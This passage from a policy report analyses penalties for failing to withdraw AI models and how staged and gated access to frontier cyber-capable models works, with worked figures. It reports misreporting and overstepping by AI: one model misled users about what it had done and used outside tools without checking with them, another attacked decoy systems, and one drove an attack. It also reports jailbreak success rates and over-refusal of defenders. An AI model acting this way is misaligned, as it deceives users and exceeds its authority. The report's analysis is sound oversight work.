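| US export controls | Commerce Department | No | Only in dealings with the department | In effect, by requiring a licence | $1 million per criminal violation, and prison |
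| US deception law | FTC | Indirectly | Yes | Possibly, as part of a settlement | Generally none for a first offence |
| Customer contract | The customer | Only if the contract includes it | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually capped by the contract |

### When a penalty outweighs the cost of withdrawing

Whether any of these penalties would change a company's decision depends on what a withdrawal costs. For a company that considers only money, a penalty secures a withdrawal if

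*p* × *S* > *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the authorities detect the breach and impose the sanction, *S* is the size of the sanction, and *L* is what the company loses by withdrawing the model.

Suppose a model earns $20 million a day and the company would need 18 days to fix it. Withdrawing the model for that long would cost $360 million. A $1 million penalty wouldn't outweigh that loss, even if the company were certain to pay it. A $900 million fine would outweigh it if the chance of paying were above 40%, because 40% of $900 million is $360 million.

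The next table applies the same test to the laws above. The training cost and turnover figures are invented.

| Sanction | Amount | Chance needed to outweigh $360 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | Can't |
| SB 53, one violation for each of 18 days | $18 million | Can't |
| SB 1047, first violation, $1 billion of training compute | $100 million | Can't |
| SB 1047, later violation, same model | $300 million | Can't |
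| EU maximum, $30 billion turnover | $900 million | Over 40% |
| EU maximum, $60 billion turnover | $1.8 billion | Over 20% |

California's penalty is far too small to compel an expensive withdrawal on its own. In this example, fines for 360 violations at the maximum rate would only equal the loss from withdrawal. Even the vetoed bill's fines would have been too small, though its injunctions might have worked. The EU's maximum fine could be enough, but regulators rarely start with the maximum.

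The company pays the fine only if the regulator learns of the breach, brings a case and wins. Suppose the chances of these steps are 60%, 80% and 80%, each assuming the previous step has happened. The chance of a fine is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 38%. That makes the expected fine about $346 million, and the company does slightly better by leaving the model on sale.

Delay weakens the penalty further. If the company pays the $900 million fine three years later and discounts future payments at 10% a year, the fine is equivalent to paying about $676 million today. The chance of having to pay must then exceed 53% for the fine to deter the company.

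Reputation and liability, by contrast, lower the chance of punishment needed to deter a breach. Suppose a breach that becomes public also costs the company $200 million in lost business, and leaving the model up adds a 2% chance of a disaster for which the company would owe $5 billion, an expected cost of $100 million. The $900 million fine then needs only about a 24% chance of being imposed, since 0.24 × ($900 million + $200 million) + $100 million is about $364 million. For simplicity, this assumes that the public learns of the breach only if the authorities punish it.

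With the SB 53 penalty in place of the EU fine, the total loss is at most $301 million even if exposure is certain, so the company still saves money by doing nothing. But reputation and liability make up $300 million of that, so for a company in California, a state investigation may matter mainly for the publicity and the evidence it gives plaintiffs.

These figures leave out a good deal, including that some executives would withdraw a dangerous model even at a loss, while others would keep it running because they were too confident that it was safe. They still show that a larger fine can make up for a low chance of detection only up to a point. At a 5% chance, the fine would have to exceed $7.2 billion, and a fine that large also gives a company a stronger reason to hide the incident, unless it gets a substantial discount for reporting it.

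Anyone with an account can see whether a company has obeyed an order to withdraw a model from general public access, so the chance of detecting disobedience is close to 100%. The penalty therefore only has to exceed what the company would lose by withdrawing the model. If the model earns $20 million a day, a penalty of $21 million for each day of disobedience would be enough, provided that the company expects to pay it.

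Raising the penalty for a broken promise also discourages companies from making one, as long as they write the promises themselves. If breaking a withdrawal clause could cost a company $900 million and having no clause costs nothing, its lawyers will advise it to leave the clause out, which SB 53 allows. To get both the clause and the penalty, a legislature would have to require companies to state when they will withdraw a model, as SB 1047 did for shutdowns, and check that the conditions aren't so extreme that they could never occur.

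## How staged and gated access work

Withdrawing a model is disruptive mainly because so many people already use it. A company can reduce that disruption by giving fewer people access at first, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2026 with their most capable models.

Staged release means widening access in steps, with a decision before each step. Gated access means limiting a model, or its riskier functions, to approved users. Ordinary customers have to qualify for gated access, whereas a staged release only requires them to wait.

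Staged access suits dangers the company doesn't know about yet. If a new model has a hidden flaw, it's better for a thousand people to run into it than a hundred million. Gated access suits dangers the company knows about but can't remove without making the model useless to people who need it. The usual example is skill at breaking into computers, which the staff who defend those computers also need.

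Staging also depends on the company deciding after each step whether to go on to the next. A company that opens its model to another group every Monday, whatever went wrong the week before, is following a timetable without making that decision.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake text. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In between, it also used gated access on a small scale by letting a few research partners study the larger versions.

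OpenAI couldn't reverse any of these steps, because it was publishing the weights. It didn't fully control the pace either, since two researchers from Brown University released their own replica of the largest version in August.

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) named an approach in which the developer hosts the model and the interface limits what people can do with it and how much they can learn about its inner workings. The developer can offer different functions to different people and return to an earlier stage of access if something goes wrong. Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 schemes all work this way.

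### Getting through a gate

Anthropic's help page for its Cyber Verification Program describes a gated scheme that gives approved security professionals Claude models with fewer of the safeguards that block hacking. The scheme has had three tiers since October 6, 2026.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who may apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
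| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests (simulated attacks) and writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently slower |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations | 25 | None |

Suppose a small penetration testing firm wants Red Team Access. It would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Eligibility.** An administrator applies once for the whole firm, from a business account.
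2. **Identity.** The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number. The person applying needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
3. **Evidence.** A recent credit for discovering a software flaw, or a recognised testing accreditation, is enough. Without such proof, the firm must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with qualifications in offensive security, and a recent work sample or client reference.
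4. **Security.** The firm attests that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and replaces its access keys at least every seven days.
5. **Terms.** Staff may use the model only on the firm's own systems. Working for clients needs a separate approval, and under the usual arrangement the clients never prompt the model or see its raw output.
6. **Safeguards.** Anthropic loosens the cyber safeguards to match the tier and leaves the biology ones alone. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data stay off limits in every tier.
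7. **Logging.** Anthropic keeps records of use so that it can look for misuse. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives the default period for its Mythos models as 30 days.
8. **Revocation.** Anthropic can narrow or end the firm's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

As Anthropic describes it, the fourth step relies on the applicant's word. Organisations that were already exempt from data retention can also stay exempt from the logging rule, which leaves Anthropic with less to inspect if one of them misuses a model. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support the human review of safety alerts that the scheme normally requires, so Anthropic admits only exempt organisations there.

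One of the rules is stricter than anything in the safety frameworks because it has a precise trigger and an automatic consequence. If a firm that uses Anthropic's API exceeds its limit of 75 users, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it's back within the limit. However, Anthropic loses very little by suspending one customer.

OpenAI has a similar rule about clients in its scheme for security companies. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* explains that access to the model stays with the approved partner and doesn't pass to the partner's customers. Depending on the work, safeguards can include identity checks, an agreed scope for each test, logging and human oversight.

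### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic's first gated release in 2026 was much simpler and had no application portal. On April 7 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

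Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners for defensive work: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which it did not name. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes Anthropic as the first AI company to limit a new model in this way, though OpenAI set a modest precedent when it shared GPT-2 with research partners.

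On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, and each maintained code where a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Anthropic was more specific about results than about what had to happen before it let more people in. It had promised a public report within 90 days, and by the June expansion it had announced that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. For the expansion itself, it cited several weeks of collaboration with partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, but named no test that the first stage had passed.

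Anthropic said that general release would require highly robust safeguards against misuse, which it and, to its knowledge, every other developer had "yet to develop". One week later it put Claude Fable 5 on general sale.

These two positions may be compatible. In the June 2 post, Anthropic described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, since they deliberately blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic also says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers on safeguards in the month before the launch, so the work was probably well advanced by June 2. But someone who had read only the June 2 post would have expected a much longer wait, and couldn't have known which result would end the wait.

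### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released a single model in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The public got Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which has fewer.

After the June suspension, the US government also helped decide who could use Mythos 5. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on which other domestic and foreign partners could regain access to Mythos 5.

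In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that Enterprise customers could run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, which scans their code for flaws and suggests fixes. Customers could therefore benefit from the model's skill without having an open-ended conversation with it about hacking. SecurityWeek reported that broader access through the Cyber Verification Program would follow. In October, Anthropic opened the three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into Specialized Access.

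By then, a freelance researcher with a passport and a paid account could apply for access to a Mythos model and expect an answer in two days. Six months earlier, access had been available only through Glasswing.

Anthropic has also made the public version less restrictive. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks on cyber requests fell by about 60% and on biology requests by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release.

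The fall in blocks doesn't show whether the safeguards are still as strong. Suppose Anthropic's old classifiers blocked 950 harmless requests and 50 dangerous ones, and the new classifiers block only 450 of those 1,000. If the 450 include all 50 dangerous requests, then 550 harmless requests now get through and the safeguards are no weaker. If they include only 30, then 20 dangerous requests now get an answer, and the total still falls by 55%. Only adversarial testing can distinguish the two cases.

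### The rollout of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI combined staged and gated access. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it hadn't yet released. Three days later, it introduced two access tiers for approved defenders, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

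OpenAI's *Path to Astra* then set out a plan to give access for advanced cyber work first to a group of testers and later to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, while the model itself would become available more widely. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the testers were people and organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. They included the US government and companies in OpenAI's existing trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

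GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of Daybreak organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and developers were to follow "in the coming days". These later users would get the model, but not its full hacking functions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the launch version as limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, with exploit writing blocked.

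TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman apologized to users frustrated by even this short wait and promised broader access soon. Those users hadn't lost anything they already had, so a company that withdrew a popular model for safety reasons could expect a worse reaction.

OpenAI published some of its evidence before the launch. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models difficult tasks and planted decoy systems that were off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of comparable runs, while Astra kept to its task.

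These are the company's own tests, and 91.5% is a big improvement, but it still leaves a lot for the other safeguards to stop. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. To prevent this, OpenAI would need to notice the repeated attempts and close the account before one succeeded, or keep the most dangerous functions away from people it hasn't checked.

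OpenAI told Fortune that it would widen access to Astra's cyber functions once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration", and that it would watch how the model performed among the testers. This condition was vague, and there was no published number that outsiders could use to check whether it had been met.

The table compares the steps so far.

| Step | Who got in | Stated criteria | Stated basis for widening access | What the company published |
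|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 11 named partners and over 40 others | They build or maintain critical software | Robust safeguards before any general release | Test results, and details of some repaired flaws |
| Glasswing expansion, June | About 150 more organisations | An attack on their code could be catastrophic, and they meet security requirements | The same | The number of flaws found, and members' industries |
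| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | The public for Fable, a few Glasswing partners for Mythos | Trusted partners, for defensive work | Government approval, after the suspension | An account of the safeguards and the suspension |
| Cyber Verification Program, October | Applicants who qualify for a tier | Detailed lists for each tier | Separate approval for each applicant | The criteria and review times |
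| GPT-6 Astra, September | Unnamed testers for the full cyber functions, Daybreak organisations and then paying customers for the rest | Testers protect critical infrastructure | OpenAI's confidence in the model's "calibration" | Some refusal and decoy tests |

### GPT-6.1 Astra and what followed

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of Astra's next version. This is the most extreme form of staged release, in which the company decides not to begin the first stage.

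Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* gives two reasons for the cancellation, drawn from The Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also occasionally continued a task without checking with the user, and used outside tools and services when that could be risky. It was an improvement in other ways, writing better and giving up less easily.

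Gated access would have done little about either problem. Identity checks and evidence of good character keep out people who would misuse a model, but here the model's own behaviour could have harmed an honest customer. A bank's security team might pass every check and then find that the model had accessed systems nobody had asked it to touch. OpenAI could have staged the release, starting with a few customers who understood the risk, but it would have been giving them a model it already knew was flawed.

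The cancellation delayed OpenAI by less than two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems, which it said was a separate matter. It had recently resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

OpenAI had hoped to reuse GPT-6.1's base model in later versions, so part of the unreleased model may still reach users under another name. Bloomberg's launch report says the new version's slides and spreadsheets follow users' instructions more closely. This doesn't show that the model stays within its authority when it acts on someone's computer, and the report gives no test result for the behaviour that stopped GPT-6.1's release.

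OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the rating that had led to the cautious rollout in September. This time, the model was already available to paying ChatGPT subscribers and through the API, according to InfoCity's Russian-language launch report, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). Astra was also the first public OpenAI model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters in response.

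The two launches were 75 days apart. OpenAI may have learned enough from the first to justify wider initial access for the second, but people outside the company can see only that the initial access was wider.

### What outsiders can verify about a gate

Anyone with an ordinary account can check that the public doesn't have access. They can request a gated model by name and get an error, or give the public version a borderline request and see whether it refuses. With Fable, the second check doesn't require a dangerous prompt, because the classifiers also block some harmless ones and users are notified when this happens.

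It's much harder to find out who does have access. Anthropic's two Glasswing announcements covered roughly 200 organisations and named 11 of them. OpenAI kept its Astra testers secret, although its *Daybreak Defense Network* names companies such as Cisco, Cloudflare, CrowdStrike and Darktrace that build its cyber models into their products. Some members publicise their own admission, as the security company ArmorCode did in August after joining Anthropic's programme (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). Such announcements can confirm that a particular company has access, but they don't provide a full list, and the members with the most sensitive work are the least likely to make one public.

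Companies have decent reasons for secrecy, since a list of everyone with access to a powerful hacking model would also be a list of targets for thieves. Hashing the list could help. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it published hashes of its notes on unrepaired flaws, so that it could later prove what it had known in April without telling attackers anything in the meantime. It could do the same with the admission list, adding a long random number before hashing so that nobody could guess the contents. In a dispute, an auditor could then check that the company had produced the same list it held on that date. The hash wouldn't reveal customers who had been given access but left off the list, so the auditor would also need the access logs.

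Outsiders can apply for access to test whether a developer follows its published criteria. Under Anthropic's rules, an unaccredited testing firm registered less than a year ago shouldn't get Red Team Access. If Anthropic wrongly approved 5% of such firms, 60 honest applications would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one approval. Nobody seems to have tried this, and it would only detect careless screening. Submitting forged documents would be a more informative test, but probably illegal.

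A company's reasons for widening access are the hardest part of the process for outsiders to see, because they consist mostly of the company's own confidence. A company that widened access early under commercial pressure could give the same public explanation as one that had waited for good evidence. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales to cyber defenders as a critical source of revenue, so commercial pressure exists even while access is restricted.

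Unapproved people can also gain access, because an identity check establishes who applied for an account but someone else may use it later. A stolen key soon stops working under the seven-day limit, and Defense Access will also stop accepting long-lived keys on December 15, 2026.

Outsiders have little chance of detecting a leak. Albergotti's unnamed source said that the White House suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos, which is far from a confirmed case. The telecommunications company that lost its access in the spring isn't a confirmed leak either, because Anthropic had given it access. Confirming a leak would normally require the access logs, so the public depends on the AI company, its cloud partners or an investigator to disclose it.

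### Large firms, small firms and slow defenders

Project Glasswing drew complaints about fairness from the start. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology blog, argued in April that outsiders couldn't judge whether the membership was fair or sufficient because the criteria were opaque, and that other security teams had no published way to join. It also pointed out that Microsoft, Nvidia and AWS had their own strategic interests in the project.

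Other complaints came from defenders who could use the public models but were often blocked by the safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many had faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Defenders often have to ask the same questions as attackers to find out whether a flaw is serious, and a classifier can't distinguish between the two.

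Both companies accept that more defenders need access. OpenAI says it aims to put its best models "in the hands of trusted defenders everywhere" before attackers use AI at scale. In August it gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing members and other participants, donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, and later added $35 million in credits for open-source work. It also cut its prices. Once the credits ran out, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, while Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40.

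Anthropic's best argument for expanding access slowly is that software flaws are now harder to check, report and repair than to find. In June it described that work as the bottleneck. The first 50 or so partners had found over 10,000 serious flaws in about eight weeks, and volunteers maintain much of the affected open-source software. Giving the model to thousands more people at that point might mostly have added to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. The argument is weaker for a company that wants to scan its own code and has staff ready to fix it, because its findings wouldn't add to anyone else's backlog.

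Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If so, each month that defenders go without access leaves them less time to prepare before those models arrive.

The October programme addresses much of the April complaint because its criteria are now public and individuals can apply. It still favours established firms for the most powerful functions. A freelance penetration tester can't get Red Team Access, however skilled they are, and a new firm has to wait a year or obtain one of the accepted credentials. An in-house team needs proof of a security programme, such as an annual report, a recognised certificate or a bug bounty scheme that has paid outside researchers for at least 12 months. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, which may be awkward for a power company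 outside the US.

Some of this unfairness is unavoidable in any effective gate, because a long public record is hard to fake and new businesses don't have one. Looser criteria would help both small firms and impostors. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will eventually need the most advanced cyber tools. With that many users, it would have to rely much less on vetting applicants and much more on monitoring how they use the tools.

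## Whether limited access reduces the need for withdrawal

Gates and waiting periods keep out many people who would use a model well, so they have to prevent enough harm to be worth it. One thing they might prevent is the sudden withdrawal of a model that millions of people rely on. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Early users reveal the model's serious flaws.
2. Fewer people use the flawed model while the company responds.
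3. The company acts on what it learns.
4. Withdrawing a model from a few users costs less, so a promise to withdraw it is easier to keep.

All four are plausible, but each of them fails in some realistic cases.

### What two early stages can save

Imagine a flaw that each user has a one-in-a-million chance of noticing on any given day, and a company that needs three days to withdraw the model once somebody notices. If the company releases the model to 10 million users at once, they will spend 30 million user-days with the flawed model during those three days. (A user-day is one person using the model for one day.)

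If the company admits 1,000 users for 30 days, then 100,000 users for another 30 days, and only then everyone, the two limited stages add up to 3.03 million user-days. The chance that nobody notices the flaw in that time is 0.999999 to the power of 3,030,000, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that someone notices it before everyone has access.

| When somebody notices | Chance | User-days during the response | Chance × user-days |
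|---|---|---|---|
| With 1,000 users | 3% | 3,000 | About 90 |
| With 100,000 users | 92% | 300,000 | About 277,000 |
| After full release | 5% | 30 million | About 1.45 million |
| Expected total | | | About 1.7 million |

Staging cuts the expected exposure during the response by about 94%. The exposure before anybody notices averages a million user-days with or without staging. Most of what remains comes from the 5% of cases that the stages miss, so extending the second stage from 30 days to 60 helps a lot, reducing the expected total to about 360,000.

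Withdrawing a model quickly reduces exposure almost as much as staging its release. Anthropic took under five hours to switch off its models after the June order. At that speed, a full release to 10 million users would result in about 2.1 million user-days of exposure. Staging the release as well would reduce that to about 120,000.

### Whether early users find the flaw

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recommends gradual access because it lets developers watch for unexpected uses and adjust their safeguards. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) makes the same case for video generators, where real-world use may reveal that a model needs further training to remove an ability.

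However, limited access goes to people who are unlikely to misuse the model. If the flaw appears only when someone tries to build a weapon, a hospital's security team may never find it. The next table repeats the example with early users who are less likely than the public to reveal the flaw.

| Early users' chance of noticing, compared with the public's | Caught before full release | Expected user-days during the response |
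|---|---|---|
| The same | 95% | 1.7 million |
| Half | 78% | 6.8 million |
| A tenth | 26% | 22 million |
| Zero | 0% | 30 million |

In the last row, the company has waited two months and learned nothing about this flaw. Worse, it may be more confident than before.

The best answer is to pay testers to attempt the misuse. If each of 100 testers has a one-in-a-thousand chance per day of finding the flaw, together they are as likely to find it within 30 days as 100,000 ordinary users are. The UK AI Security Institute's quick success against Fable 5 suggests that a few skilled attackers can be as likely to find a flaw as a great many ordinary users.

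Testers still miss ways past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's statement of June 12, government, private and internal teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Amazon's researchers found another way past them within two days of release. The public also spends far more hours attacking models. If a model has 200 million users and one in 100,000 of them spends an hour attacking it, that's already 2,000 hours.

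A release stage also tests only the version that its users receive. Project Glasswing's partners had used Mythos Preview for two months before the launch, but without Fable 5's extra safeguards. They could have learned a great deal about the model's hacking skills without finding any flaws in the classifiers in those safeguards.

### Whether fewer people are at risk

The number of users is a reasonable measure of potential harm when a model gives its own users bad advice, but a poor one when the harm falls on other people, because one successful attacker can damage a power grid that serves millions. Limited access can still help by reducing the number of attackers. If one user in 100,000 is malicious, a full release to 10 million people includes about 100 attackers, while a limited release to 100,000 includes about one.

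When the model itself causes the harm, there may be no outside users whose access could be limited. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the main driver of the Hugging Face attack was a research model that OpenAI used only internally.

Commey mainly objects that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something similar elsewhere. A state agency might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A small hospital probably can't do any of these, so limiting access could delay defenders longer than the most dangerous attackers.

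In his model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate *λ*. The chance that a group still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−*λt*), which is also the share of the AI model's usefulness that a public release would add for that group. In his baseline, well-resourced attackers wait 1.05 years on average for a substitute and ordinary defenders wait 1.43 years. A release after one year would therefore add 39% of the full benefit for those attackers and 50% for defenders. Casual attackers, who have hardly any alternative, would gain almost 100%.

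On these figures, limiting access is most effective at keeping out casual attackers, but it also keeps out quite a few defenders. Whether that's a good trade depends on how much harm casual attackers would do. Commey presents his rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Each of the four release policies he compares, from controlled access to barely restricted weights, is the best under some assumptions.

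Some evidence suggests that restrictions hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, commercial models refused to help because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company finished the investigation with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model it ran on its own servers. Commey cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. In addition, the refusals came from safeguards, which a tier for approved users, such as Anthropic's Defense Access, can loosen if the victim applied before the attack.

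Limiting access to a model also seems to delay the wider availability of similar capabilities for less time than it used to. Commey cites a July 2026 estimate from the UK AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

### Whether the company acts on what it learns

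OpenAI released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o although its expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the US administration claimed in June 2026 that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's finding. Anthropic considered the finding minor. OpenAI did act on unwelcome results when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, but no customer had that model yet.

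Staged release has the same weakness that undermines a promise to withdraw a model, because the company judges its own evidence. Its one advantage is that outsiders know when the company decides to expand access. They can't see whether it ignored an incident, but when it lets in another 100,000 people, they can ask what the earlier users found.

A company could make the answer easier to check by publishing in advance the conditions for the next stage of release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that developers should tie releases to concrete, testable safety criteria. Commey wants a period of early access for defenders to end when they reach milestones such as tested patches. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published conditions this specific for its most capable models.

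Commey points out that a company that profits from exclusive access may restrict access for too long, while one that wants its model to become an industry standard may widen access too soon. A decision to widen access is therefore weak evidence that the earlier stage went well.

Someone outside the company could take part in the decision. According to DW, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary scheme in which developers offer the US government a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. This gives officials time to object, but only to models that developers choose to offer.

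### Whether a small withdrawal is easier to carry out

A model that earns $20 million a day from 10 million users earns $2 a day from each. Withdrawing it for 18 days costs $360 million if everyone has access, $3.6 million if 100,000 people do, and $36,000 if only 1,000 do. California's maximum fine for a single violation, $1 million, is less than the two larger losses, but it outweighs the $36,000 loss if the company thinks the chance of having to pay is above 3.6%. The law could therefore be strong enough to force a withdrawal during a first stage of limited access, even though it is far too weak to force one after full release.

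Early users may be worth much more than $2 a day, however, and their work may be important. While Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift its order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders". A gated model with few users can still be hard to withdraw when the users selected for access are organisations that protect everyone else.

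O'Brien and colleagues suggest using an allowlist to keep access open for the organisations with the most important uses, but this isn't always safe. In one of their invented cases, the company considers an allowlist but rejects it because attackers could break into the approved accounts and keep using the model.

Staged release also makes withdrawal easier only during the early stages. If a flaw appears a year after full release, perhaps because someone has invented a new way to prompt the model, withdrawing it will disappoint as many customers as if the company had never staged the release. The company therefore still needs a plan for withdrawing the model after full release.

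### Two readings of the June suspension

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest thing to a real test of whether limited access reduces the need for withdrawal, because one model was generally available and the other had limited access.

On a pessimistic reading, limiting access to Mythos 5 achieved nothing. Only a small number of partners had the model, and Amazon's jailbreak was in Fable 5, yet the order covered both. Bloomberg's account of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter mentioned no reason for the order. However, Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the letter cited a risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. Access limits are meant to keep such users out, but the government wasn't willing to rely on Anthropic's.

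The way access returned supports a more favourable reading of limited access. Lutnick's letter of June 26 let organisations named in an annex use Mythos 5 again. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. The public had to wait until July 1 for Fable 5. Officials could approve named organisations because Mythos 5 went to identifiable partners, whereas nobody could have drawn up such a list for Fable's hundreds of millions of users.

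The favourable reading seems right, but it amounts only to vetted US organisations getting their model back five days earlier. Officials may also have wanted to help critical infrastructure operators first, however the model had been released. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", so organisations on it had little assurance of keeping access.

The suspension also shows that a developer limiting access has to record the right facts about its users, since even the approved partners lost access because Anthropic didn't check nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality. Such controls would have helped in June, but the next order might depend on users' employers or locations. Collecting everything a regulator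 could ask about would be expensive and intrusive.

### Withdrawal and limited access compared

| | Withdrawal after release | Staged or gated access |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can verify | That public access has ended, but not whether the company ignored an earlier trigger | That the public is shut out, but not who has access or why the company widened it |
| Who can enforce it | The European Commission within the EU; the US Commerce Department through export licences; California if the promise is in the compliance framework | The same bodies; the Commerce Department can also approve named users, as it did in June |
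| Cost of a mistaken decision | An unnecessary withdrawal breaks products that people rely on; a late one leaves every user exposed | An unnecessary gate holds back defenders and small firms; a loose one exposes people much as a full release would |
| Pressure from competitors | Customers may leave for good | A competitor may release first, which also reduces what the gate protects |
| Effect on open-weight models | None on copies that people have already downloaded | Strong until the company publishes the weights, then none |

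In the invented example, the two stages delay 10 million people by 60 days, which loses about 597 million user-days even if the model has no flaw. A mistaken withdrawal lasting 19 days loses only 190 million, but each lost day probably hurts more because the withdrawal interrupts work already under way.

The delay also looks large relative to the exposure it prevents if flaws are rare. If one model in 100 has the flaw in the example, staging avoids an average of about 283,000 exposed user-days per model, or one for roughly every 2,100 user-days of delay. Staging could still be worthwhile for a model that might help somebody attack a power grid, but not for one whose most serious flaw is flattering users.

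A company can both limit access to a model and keep the option of withdrawing it. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* that developers should never rely on a single layer of defence. Their example is a US bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. On one bomb, three of the four safety mechanisms failed, and only the last prevented an explosion.

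Staged release and withdrawal together give the most protection when they fail for different reasons. If each independently misses 10% of serious flaws, only 1% get past both. But if the same executives dismiss the same warning both times, the combined failure rate could stay close to 10%. Giving an outside body a say in at least one of the decisions would make the two safeguards more independent.

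### Why staging matters most before weights are published

In the example, a missed flaw in a hosted model exposes 10 million users for three days, or 30 million user-days. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so exposure to a flaw in an open-weight model lasts as long as people use the model. If 10 million people keep using it for a year, the exposure is 3.65 billion user-days.

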